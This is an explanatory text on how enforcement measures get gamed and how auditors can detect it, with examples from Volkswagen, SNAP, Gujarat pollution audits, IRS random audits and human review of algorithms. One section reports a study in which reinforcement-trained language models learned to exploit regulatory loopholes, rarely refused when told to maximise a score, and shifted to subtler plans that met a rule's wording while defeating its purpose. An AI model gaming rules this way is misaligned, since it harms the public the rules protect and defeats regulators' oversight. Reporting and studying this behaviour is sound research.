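If an agency ignores missing readings, a plant can lower its average by failing to record its worst days. Zou told Resources Radio that when too much of a plant's data is missing, the federal Acid Rain Program fills the gaps with the highest recent reading. If a plant's recent readings range from 80 to 150, a missing day then counts as 150, so the plant gains from losing a reading only if the true figure was above 150. Zou said compliance with the programme's data requirements was very high.

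### Behaving well only under test

Volkswagen's cars could recognise an emissions test whenever it took place, so testing on random dates would not have exposed the company. In September 2015 the EPA accused it of installing illegal software in nearly half a million diesel cars. The software recognised tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

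The laboratory readings were accurate, and the cars were clean during the test. The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for cheating, attached portable equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times.

An agency therefore needs to know how people might game a signal before it pays for a check. A second source of data can expose a false poverty score, but a second monitor running on the same days as the first would have given similar readings. Testing a car on a surprise date doesn't help if the car's software can still detect a laboratory test.

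### Whether to keep the scoring rule secret

Agencies often withhold the details of their scoring rules so that people can't game them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, accepts in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that preventing gaming can be a legitimate reason to limit disclosure in enforcement. It adds that more openness may be appropriate when an agency decides individual cases and has to give reasons.

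The argument for secrecy is strongest when a signal is easy to fake and the software only decides whom to check. If a tax authority published the exact expense claim that triggered an audit, it could expect many claims just below that amount. A flagged taxpayer can still show the examiner that the return is correct. But when software stops a benefit, the recipient needs to know why. In the earlier Robodebt example, Anna could have corrected the error with a few payslips if somebody had told her how the software calculated her debt.

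Legal duties also favour disclosure. People affected by an American agency's system may argue in court that it denied them due process, produced an arbitrary decision, or amounts to a new rule that the agency should have put out for public comment. European law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder too. When Elzayn and colleagues studied racial gaps in tax audits, they had to simulate the confidential selection process.

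Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version (2025) of a paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, deciphered the lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

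A company with 500 flats can study how an inspectorate selects flats by comparing the ones inspectors visit with the ones they don't. A landlord with one flat learns almost nothing from his own experience. Keeping the selection rule secret may therefore hide it from the small landlord but not from the company, which can also game it more easily.

Agencies and companies often combine secrecy with retraining, so that the software can learn from people's changed behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this approach fails. The original rule had a squared error of 0.25 on old data but about 4,200 once people had responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next retraining brought it back to about 4,200, and the system was still alternating between these two levels after 1,000 rounds. A rule designed from the start to account for people's responses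 had an error of about 7. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show a large effect, and in some other settings retraining settles on a stable rule.

Agencies can disclose different information to different audiences. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies consider whether they need to be transparent to the public, the courts, Congress or their own officials. An agency could let an auditor inspect the whole system, tell the public which kinds of data the system uses and show each person the facts behind decisions about them. The Conference also warns agencies not to buy proprietary systems unless people inside and outside the agency can get enough information about how those systems work.

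### Scoring rules that can be public

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy an organisation loses by publishing its rule, and whether better design could reduce the loss. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how the owners used their phones, similar to the apps lenders use to estimate whether a borrower will repay.

In some weeks, participants received a payment regardless of how they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example by making more calls. The results showed that participants could increase texts more easily than calls, and outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones.

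The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that a participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. They randomly varied two things:

- The formula was either a standard one, which assumed that people would behave as before, or a "strategy-robust" one, which allowed for the cost of changing each behaviour.
- The app either kept the formula secret or displayed it, with a calculator that showed how much each behaviour would earn.

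High earners in the sample tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The standard formula for income therefore deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The robust formula cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because people could easily change how many they sent. It reduced the reward for calls by less, to 0.542 cents.

| All characteristics together | Typical error in payment, secret formula | Typical error in payment, public formula |
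|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. The public robust formula had an error only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard one, so it avoided about 59 per cent of the error that publication added. On data from weeks without incentives, however, the robust formula was slightly less accurate (an error of $3.74 against $3.66). For income alone, the difference between the two public formulas was too small to rule out chance.

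The experiment also provides some evidence that secrecy makes gaming harder. When participants didn't know the formula, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, while 75 per cent went in the direction the formula rewarded when they could see it. But participants had only about a week for each challenge, whereas a real agency's rule could leak over years. The researchers also never gave anyone a secret formula for a characteristic after showing them a public one for it.

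People also differed in their ability to game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to game as someone at the 10th, the same ratio as between the companies and the other landlords in the hypothetical city. A formula can allow for the average person's ability, but it will still reward those most skilled at gaming it.

An enforcement agency would have trouble copying this method, because it could hardly pay landlords to inflate their scores to learn what doing so costs them. It might survey people instead. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) compares formulas based on measured costs with formulas based on costs estimated from a survey. The paper's model predicts that, in a public formula for income, the survey estimates would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from measured costs. For intelligence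 they would have achieved none, although even the measured costs made little difference. Nobody tested these predictions by using the survey-based formulas to pay participants.

The phone data also predicted income and intelligence poorly to begin with, and participants were competing for only a few dollars. A landlord who could lose his licence will try harder to game the system. The experiment shows that an organisation can reduce the harm from openness, but the 9.3 per cent figure applies to this app and these rewards.

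An agency could instead score only causes of the outcome it cares about. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, give the example of an exam, which leads students to study. They note that this restriction can make predictions less accurate. The inspectorate would have to give up signals such as tenants' complaints, which may identify dangerous flats even though silencing the tenants would make nobody safer.

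### Language models that find gaps in rules

People also have to work out how to game a rule, and software may make that easier. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models trained by reinforcement learning would learn to exploit gaps in regulations without being told to look for them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has earned high scores.

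They built 72 simulated rule systems. In 32 of these, they reconstructed real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known gaps. Another 20 had invented rules with a deliberate gap, and the last 20 moved those invented rules to fictional worlds. Training worked as follows:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, and proposes a plan for getting the best outcome.
2. A second language model works out what the plan would lead to and scores the result.
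3. Training makes high-scoring plans more likely.
4. If a plan exploits a gap, the system adds a rule to close it, and the process repeats.

In the systems based on real regulations, the trained model found 61 per cent of the gaps that authorities later closed, while four other models found between 46 and 52 per cent. About 91 per cent of the trained model's strategies matched a known gap. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed its first success but had little effect on how many gaps it eventually found.

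The usual safeguards in language models did little to prevent this. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. When asked to review their own strategies, the models identified only 37 per cent as exploitative. After each gap was closed, the trained model moved on to subtler plans that complied with the new wording but still defeated its purpose. This resembles the creative compliance that lawyers devise for their clients.

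Training made less difference than the paper's title suggests. An untrained copy of the model that produced the same number of plans found 54 per cent of the historical gaps. With the invented rules, training did no better than the best of the simpler methods, and in the fictional worlds the untrained model found more gaps than the trained one (61 per cent against 52). Any user who asked the untrained model for the highest score could therefore have found many of the gaps. The historical gaps were public knowledge, so the model might have read about them, but its success in the fictional worlds suggests that memory is not the whole explanation.

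Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not claim to have measured economic damage. In the simulation, a plan succeeds if a language model judges that it would. In reality, somebody has to pay for the plan, find willing partners and accept the risk that a judge will interpret the rule according to its purpose. A language model also decided whether a strategy matched a known gap, although it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which might do better or worse.

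The results support the claim that a model rewarded under written rules can find ways to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. They can't show how many real firms would use such plans or what the public would lose. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators run similar simulations before a rule takes effect and have experts check the results. The housing inspectorate could do this with a draft of its scoring rule. It would still need to estimate how much each loophole would cost a landlord to use, because a landlord has no reason to spend £5,000 on a loophole to avoid an inspection that costs £500.

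## Checking whether the figures still track the purpose

Nobody can predict every way in which a measure will fail, so an agency also has to check its system while it is running. The system's own figures are what an auditor doubts, so she needs evidence from elsewhere. She can gather it in this order:

1. Measure what the law exists to achieve, using records that the system doesn't produce.
2. Draw cases at random and have someone check each of them fully.
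3. Compare the results with what the system reports.
4. Look for traces of gaming, such as a cluster of readings just inside a legal limit.
5. Read appeals and complaints as data about where the system goes wrong.

### Measuring the purpose

For the invented housing inspectorate, the auditor can use hospital records of tenants' injuries. She needs several years of records from before the software was introduced, because small counts vary by chance from year to year. If hospitals treat an average of 200 tenants a year, a year with 185 or 215 is not unusual.

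Injuries also depend on things the inspectorate doesn't control, such as a cold winter that makes people bring out old heaters. A comparison group helps account for these. If injuries fall among tenants but not among homeowners in the same city, the weather is unlikely to be the reason.

If the software reports fewer violations each year while injuries stay the same, something is wrong. The hospital records can't show whether the fault lies in the housing code, the landlords' photographs or the software, but random checks can narrow down the cause.

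### Four hundred random flats

The software reports violations in 4 per cent of the city's 10,000 flats. The auditor draws 400 flats at random from the full list, including flats the software has never flagged. Inspectors test every alarm and open every boiler in those flats, and find violations in 48 of them, or 12 per cent.

1. The share with violations is 48 ÷ 400, or 12 per cent.
2. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or about 1.6 percentage points.
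3. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 9 to 15 per cent.
4. The city therefore has somewhere between 900 and 1,500 flats with violations, while the software reports 400.

If the true rate were 4 per cent, a sample of 400 flats would contain about 16 violations, and would almost never contain 48 by chance. The auditor learns more by looking up what the software reported for each flat in the sample.

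| | Inspectors find a violation | Inspectors find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports a violation | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Software reports none | 36 | 348 | 384 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The software missed 36 of the 48 violations, though three-quarters of those it reports are real. Checking only the flagged flats would have shown the respectable hit rate but not the missed violations.

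The sample doesn't show why the misses happen. Landlords may be faking photographs, or the software may be using old records. The sample also gives only rough estimates for small groups. If 40 of the 400 flats are in one district, the interval for that district will be about 20 points wide. Rare dangers may not appear in the sample at all. If inspectors find no leaking gas pipes in 400 flats, there could still be about 75 in the city. And because the inspectors are checking flats against the housing code, they will still miss the unlit staircases.

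### Random audits of taxpayers

The IRS audits random tax returns through its National Research Program, which *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. The programme sorts taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, then draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from within the groups. Examiners go through each return almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only particular issues. The IRS uses the results to estimate total unreported tax and to train some of the software that selects ordinary audits. Even these audits miss some evasion, perhaps especially at high incomes, so the IRS adjusts its estimates statistically.

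The people chosen must give up time to provide this knowledge, although nothing suggests they did anything wrong. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, about 53 per cent of randomly chosen taxpayers had underpaid by less than $200. At that rate, about 8,000 people a year go through an unusually thorough audit for little or no extra tax. The programme had been shrinking, and the IRS was under pressure to cut it further.

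Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether the same audits could both recover money and measure non-compliance. Their method gives every return a known chance of selection, higher for riskier returns, and then corrects for the unequal chances.

The inspectorate could do the same. Suppose its software rates 1,000 of the city's 10,000 flats as high-risk. Inspectors visit 200 of these and 200 of the other 9,000, chosen at random within each group, and find violations in 60 of the high-risk flats and 20 of the others. That is 80 violations from 400 visits, compared with about 48 if all the visits had been chosen at random across the city. The raw rate of 20 per cent greatly overstates the city's rate, because half the visits went to the tenth of flats rated riskiest. The auditor corrects for this by counting each high-risk flat as 5 flats (1,000 ÷ 200) and each of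 the others as 45 (9,000 ÷ 200). Her estimate is (60 × 5) + (20 × 45) = 1,200 flats with violations, or 12 per cent.

She loses some precision because each violation in a low-risk flat now adds 45 to the total, and the interval widens to roughly 8 to 16 per cent. She also needs a record of each flat's chance of selection to make the correction.

Henderson and colleagues simulated their method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000.

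| How the simulation chose returns | Underreported tax found | Average error in estimating total underreporting | Spread of that estimate between runs | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Combined method | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, though its lead over the combined method was small enough to be chance. But its estimate of total underreporting was consistently wrong, because the software had too few audit results from returns it rated safe. The combined method's estimates were right on average but varied a lot between runs, and more audits would reduce that variation. The method had been tested only in simulation, so how taxpayers would respond to it is unknown.

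### Why a second review missed SNAP errors

The SNAP error rate also comes from random samples. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of them and combines the two sets of findings statistically. To simplify, if a state finds errors worth 4 per cent of benefits and federal reviewers find 5 per cent in the same cases, USDA raises the state's rate by about a percentage point.

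This should have exposed the states that later repaid bonuses they had received for manipulated rates, but for years it did not. The USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, explained why in September 2015. Its auditors examined 60 randomly selected cases that federal staff had already re-reviewed and found that none had received a full, independent review. Federal staff had let states send partial files and relied on the states' conclusions about matters such as household income. In 27 of the 60 cases, the state's findings were unsupported, questionable or inaccurate.

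States had also reduced errors before reporting them. One state sent 53 cases with errors to a committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16, lowering the state's reported error rate from 3.45 to 2.91 per cent. In another case, reviewers found that a household had received $164 too much. A consultant suggested averaging its child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs it had never reported, which brought the error down to $84. Reviewers didn't search as hard for mistakes in cases that looked correct, so the extra work only lowered the reported rate.

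USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, objected that 60 cases were less than 2 per cent of the 3,167 available. That objection is weak, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not its share of the total. In a simple random sample, 27 out of 60 gives an interval of about 32 to 58 per cent, and even the lower figure would be bad. The agency's stronger objection was that falling error rates might have other causes. The Inspector General blamed consultants largely because rates in seven states fell by an average of 55 per cent between the year before each state hired one and the year after.

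In 1987 a National Academy panel warned that state reviewers had a conflict of interest and recommended that federal staff do all the reviews. The Food and Nutrition Service later acknowledged "unacceptable bias" in the process in its *SNAP QC Update* and announced that federal reviewers would get more data for checking incomes. States still do the first review, even though the coming charge on high error rates gives them a stronger interest in finding few errors.

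### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the people they audit. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

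Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were in the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, while those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

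Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Such false reports were about 80 per cent less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance less often under the new one, so the change can't be due simply to better auditors joining the experiment.

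About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants enlarge that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The two results are consistent because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but many stayed above the limit. An official who judged the reform by the compliance rate would have concluded that it achieved almost nothing, although less pollution was entering the water.

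The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't be certain which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. They tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Traces of gaming

The Gujarat readings also show how to test for bunching, an unnatural cluster of cases on the favourable side of a threshold. The limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 per cent as above it. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 19 per cent fell in that band and 59 per cent were above the limit.

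An auditor without a second set of readings can use the number of cases further from the threshold to estimate how many should lie near it. Suppose landlords report the carbon monoxide from their boilers, and the limit is 50 units.

| Reading | Number expected from a smooth curve | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 to 50 | 70 | 150 |
| 50 to 55 | 60 | 10 |
| 55 to 60 | 50 | 20 |
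| 60 to 65 | 40 | 40 |

There are 80 more boiler readings than expected just below the limit and 80 fewer just above it, as would happen if 80 readings had been shifted from one side to the other. SNAP doesn't count small errors, so an auditor could look for a similar surplus of errors just below the $58 threshold.

Readings can bunch just below the limit without anyone falsifying them. A landlord may adjust a boiler until it just passes, which is legal and makes it safer. Or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most boilers already met. Duflo and colleagues considered similar explanations for the plants and rejected them because the colleges' readings did not cluster below the limit. Without such readings, an auditor can use bunching only to decide where to send someone with a meter. The test also misses a landlord who invents a reading well below the limit, such as 30.

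Another check is whether people behave differently when they know they are being measured. The satellite study of American air monitors that ran one day in six compared monitored days with the days between them, and the same comparison works wherever a second source covers both. The inspectorate could give half of a random group of landlords a week's notice and visit the rest unannounced. If inspectors find violations in 5 per cent of the visits with notice and 12 per cent of those without, landlords are probably fixing or hiding things for the visit. The inspectorate has to decide by lottery who gets notice, because if it warned only the landlords it trusted, their flats might simply be safer.

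### Appeals and complaints

Agencies sometimes defend a system by pointing out that few people appeal. Suppose software imposes 10,000 penalties, of which 2,000 are wrong. Appeals come from 5 per cent of the people wrongly penalised (100 people) and 1 per cent of the others (80 people). A tribunal cancels 90 of the wrong penalties and upholds the other 90 penalties appealed.

The agency can truthfully say that more than 99 per cent of its decisions stand, and a campaigner that the tribunal overturns half of those it reviews. Neither figure is close to the real error rate of 20 per cent, because both depend on who appeals.

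People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. They may hear of it late, as in Michigan, or not know how the software reached it, as under Robodebt. Others may decide that a small penalty isn't worth the trouble. To estimate the real error rate, an auditor has to take a random sample of unappealed decisions and have someone decide them again from the original evidence.

Appeals are better at showing what kind of mistake a system makes. If 60 of the 90 successful appeals involve the same rule, the auditor knows which part of the software to examine first. She can also check whether complaints rose after a software update or came mainly from people with irregular earnings. A log of why tribunals cancelled debts might have exposed the problem with Robodebt's income averaging years earlier.

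The log should include cases that the agency dropped before a hearing. Otherwise the agency could lower its overturn rate by dropping the cases it expected to lose, while still applying the same faulty rule to everyone who didn't appeal.

### Systems missing from the public record

Outsiders can't ask for a random sample from a system they don't know exists. Britain has tried to address this with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government launched in November 2021, according to the Open Government Partnership. Public bodies use it to publish records of the algorithms that help them make decisions.

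The register's coverage is poor. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise public spending, complained in *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026) that the register held only 125 records, up from 33 a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) quotes the committee as saying that, in February 2026, only 11 of them mentioned fraud. The department in charge of the register admitted that some expected records were missing.

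A shortage of systems is unlikely to explain why there are so few fraud records. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) describes the tax and benefits departments as long-standing users of data matching and predictive modelling.

Publication may not help an auditor much either. The benefits department released operational details of an anti-fraud algorithm after years of pressure from campaigners, but Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that it heavily redacted the parts about collecting, processing and sharing data. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that the committee wants openness without giving criminals information they could use. But a department can publish error rates and the results of random checks without revealing what triggers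 an investigation.

The number of records on the register is also a performance measure, and it is easy to game. A department could register ten chatbots and leave out the model that suspends benefits. An official auditor with access to the department's contracts and internal software could draw a random sample of its systems, identify those that belong on the register, and count how many have a record. If 20 of the sampled systems belong on the register and only 5 have a record, it covers about a quarter of the systems it should.

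## Choosing safeguards and counting their cost

The auditor of the invented housing inspectorate checked random flats and found that its software misses three-quarters of the violations. She can recommend several safeguards, but they address different causes. They also take up time that inspectors could spend on dangerous boilers, and people can learn to get round them.

### Counting the opposite mistake

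If staff can improve a figure by neglecting other work, the agency can add a second figure that gets worse when they do. A welfare agency judged by its wrongful payments can reduce them by refusing anyone whose case looks complicated, so it should also count wrongful denials.

| | Ordinary checks | Strict checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people paid | 400 | 100 |
| Eligible people refused | 100 | 900 |
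| Share of recipients who are ineligible | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| All wrong decisions | 500 | 1,000 |

An official who saw only the share of ineligible recipients would choose the strict checks, which double the number of wrong decisions. But that number counts wrongful payments and wrongful denials as equally bad. Strict checks prevent 300 wrongful payments and cause 800 wrongful denials, so they are worthwhile only if a wrongful payment does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful denial. Legislators have to decide whether wrongful payments are that much more harmful.

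To count wrongful denials, caseworkers have to reopen a random sample of refused applications. If each takes three hours, a sample of 400 will occupy one caseworker for about nine months. The count also leaves out people who give up halfway through the form, so an agency could improve both figures by making the form longer.

Manheim warns that every extra measure needs its own check for gaming, and that extra measures add little if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they copy in every exam. A second measure also does little if no reward or penalty depends on it. SNAP counts wrongful denials, but states pay no penalty for them, so state managers have more reason to reduce payment errors than wrongful denials.

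### Secret, random and late measures

An agency can also make gaming less worthwhile by leaving people unsure which measure will count. Suppose the council has four measures and pays an inspector a £500 bonus for doing well. Splitting violations into several parts would improve only her closures and take effort she values at £300. If closures always decide the bonus, she gains £200 by splitting. If the council instead picks one measure by lottery at the end of the year, splitting earns her £125 on average, so she loses £175. Better inspections that improve all four measures would earn the full £500 whichever measure the council drew.

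Manheim describes this strategy and several others. Applied to the inspectorate, they look like this:

| Strategy | In the housing inspectorate | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret measure | The council tracks how often hazards come back, without telling inspectors | Inspectors cannot learn from it and may distrust their ratings | Inspectors work it out from who gets a bonus, or a manager tells them |
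| Weights chosen afterwards | The council names its measures in January and decides in December how much each counts | Inspectors wait a year for feedback | The official who sets the weights favours friends |
| Lottery | The council draws the measure that counts | Luck decides part of the reward | Somebody finds a trick that improves every measure |
| Human judgement | Senior inspectors read and rate a sample of each colleague's files | Experienced staff spend less time on visits | Inspectors flatter the people who rate them |
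| Capped target | The reward stops growing at 1,800 closures | Nobody earns anything by doing better | Everyone treats the cap as the right amount of work |

Manheim gives an aviation example of the last failure. Regulators limited airline crews' working hours, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Some crews may now work longer than they did before the limit.

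These strategies mainly address gaming. None of them would have corrected Robodebt's averaging of annual income, which was wrong from the start. Manheim supports them with reasoning and examples but offers no experiment comparing them. He notes that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness than businesses, which makes secrecy and chance harder to defend. An inspectorate could weaken this objection by having an outsider set the weights, or by publishing the rules of the lottery in advance.

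Assigning measures by lottery can also show which one works. If the inspectorate randomly chose ten of its twenty inspectors to be judged by closures and judged the rest by serious hazards, it could later compare what each group had found. With so few inspectors, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

### Measures for learning and measures for reward

An agency can keep a measure but attach no reward to it. Managers might use closures to find out which inspectors are struggling and pair them with colleagues who are doing well. This removes most of the motive for gaming, and managers can still use the figure to spot problems. However, the agency loses any extra effort that a reward would have produced. That loss may be considerable, since English hospitals apparently shortened their waits when their managers' jobs depended on it.

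The separation can also break down. Manheim cites England's phonics check, a reading test for children in their second year of school. Researchers found it useful for identifying pupils who might struggle to read, but officials soon used it to hold teachers and schools to account.

Congress tried to make such a separation permanent for tax inspectors. After Senate hearings in 1997 about aggressive tax collection, it passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998. Section 1204 has three parts:

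- Managers may not evaluate enforcement staff by records of enforcement results, such as the tax they assessed or the number of seizures they made, or set them quotas for such results.
- The IRS must evaluate all its employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly.
- Supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in a forbidden way.

A manager may still discuss whether an examiner used good judgement in a particular case.

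The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checks every year whether the IRS obeys the ban on using enforcement results to evaluate staff. For TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), auditors searched 3,598 evaluations for phrases that might indicate a violation, such as references to liens or seizures, and read the 441 documents that contained any. They found no forbidden use of enforcement results, compared with 12, 13 and 7 violations in the three previous years. But the evaluations came from three units that employ only about a tenth of the 37,000 staff covered by the ban. The auditors did not search evaluations from the Small Business/Self-Employed Division, which employs half of the covered staff.

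The quarterly certificates are weaker evidence. In 874 answers, managers indicated that someone might have broken the rule. Each should have led to a separate report, but TIGTA found only six. The IRS said that 746 of the other answers came from managers who had misunderstood the questions. If so, the certificates prove little either way, because a confused manager could just as easily deny a real violation. TIGTA also found that the form setting out the fairness standard was missing or unsigned in 29 of 142 personnel files, though a signed form would not show that the employee had treated anyone fairly.

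The 1998 law may have weakened tax enforcement a great deal. The IRS seized property about 10,000 times in 1997 and only 161 times in 1999. Section 1204 does not explain the whole drop, because other parts of the law made seizures harder and threatened staff with dismissal for certain kinds of misconduct. Some of the seizures the IRS stopped making may also have been unjustified.

Section 1204 covers employees, not software. In May 2025 TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the AI models that help it choose returns to audit. TIGTA (2025) also reports that the IRS now monitors productivity measures in its large-business division to ensure that it selects "the most productive returns". These policies can coexist with the ban, because software can't bully taxpayers to win a promotion as an employee might, and the IRS can't correct a model without knowing how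 its audits ended. To stop its models from learning to pick people who don't reply, the IRS could refine them using only audits in which an examiner had checked the evidence.

### Letting inspectors choose

Some agencies respond to uneven enforcement by taking choices away from inspectors. An experiment in Gujarat, the Indian state where the study of pollution auditors took place, suggests what agencies can lose by doing this. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and they assigned the extra inspections at random.

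The reform succeeded by the regulator's usual measures. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had already been sending inspectors to the plants it suspected most. It inspected half the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Penalties fell largely on extreme polluters, which the random inspections seldom found. Duflo and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the average inspection cost plants in the group with extra inspections about half as much as it cost other plants.

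Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model of the regulator's choices to compare the two kinds of inspection. In their simulations, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But they found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Because the experiment compared officials' choices with chance, it doesn't show that officials choose better than a good selection algorithm would.

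Discretion also has well-documented harms. Speeding fines in Florida rise sharply at certain speeds, and highway patrol officers often record a speed just below the jump to reduce a driver's fine. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that officers gave this discount to minority drivers less often than to white drivers. They estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated.

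An official who can let someone off can also take a bribe to do it. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron sent observers on 304 truck journeys in Indonesia, where they saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Assigning inspections at random gives an official less to sell, because he cannot promise a factory that nobody will visit.

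An agency can combine methods. Out of every 1,000 visits, the housing inspectorate might choose 500 by software, 350 by inspectors' judgment and 150 by lottery. Inspectors would write down their reasons before each visit they chose, and managers would compare the harm found by each method. Moving inspectors between districts would make it harder for a landlord to build a corrupt relationship with one. The arrangement would still fail if the council rewarded closures, because inspectors would use their 350 visits to find easy ones.

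### Human review

Agencies often promise that a person will check what the software decides. A reviewer can catch a mistake in an individual case, such as a debt calculated for the wrong person, but she can do little about a badly chosen measure because she sees one case at a time.

People may also defer to a computer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flying task. When a mostly reliable computer aid failed to alert its users to an event, they missed it more often than people working without the aid. They also followed some of its instructions that accurate instruments showed were wrong. Real decisions at Michigan's unemployment agency provide weaker evidence, as many of its fraud findings were wrong even when an official had taken part.

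Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault in software that scored reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong. They could draw on other information about the family, but many reviewers of automated penalties have no comparable information about the case.

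In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Even attentive reviewers can create more errors than they fix. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. If reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2 per cent of the right ones, they fix 150 errors and create 190. An agency can measure both rates by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. It should also check how long reviewers have for each case and whether managers question them when they disagree with the software.

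### Review dates and stop rules

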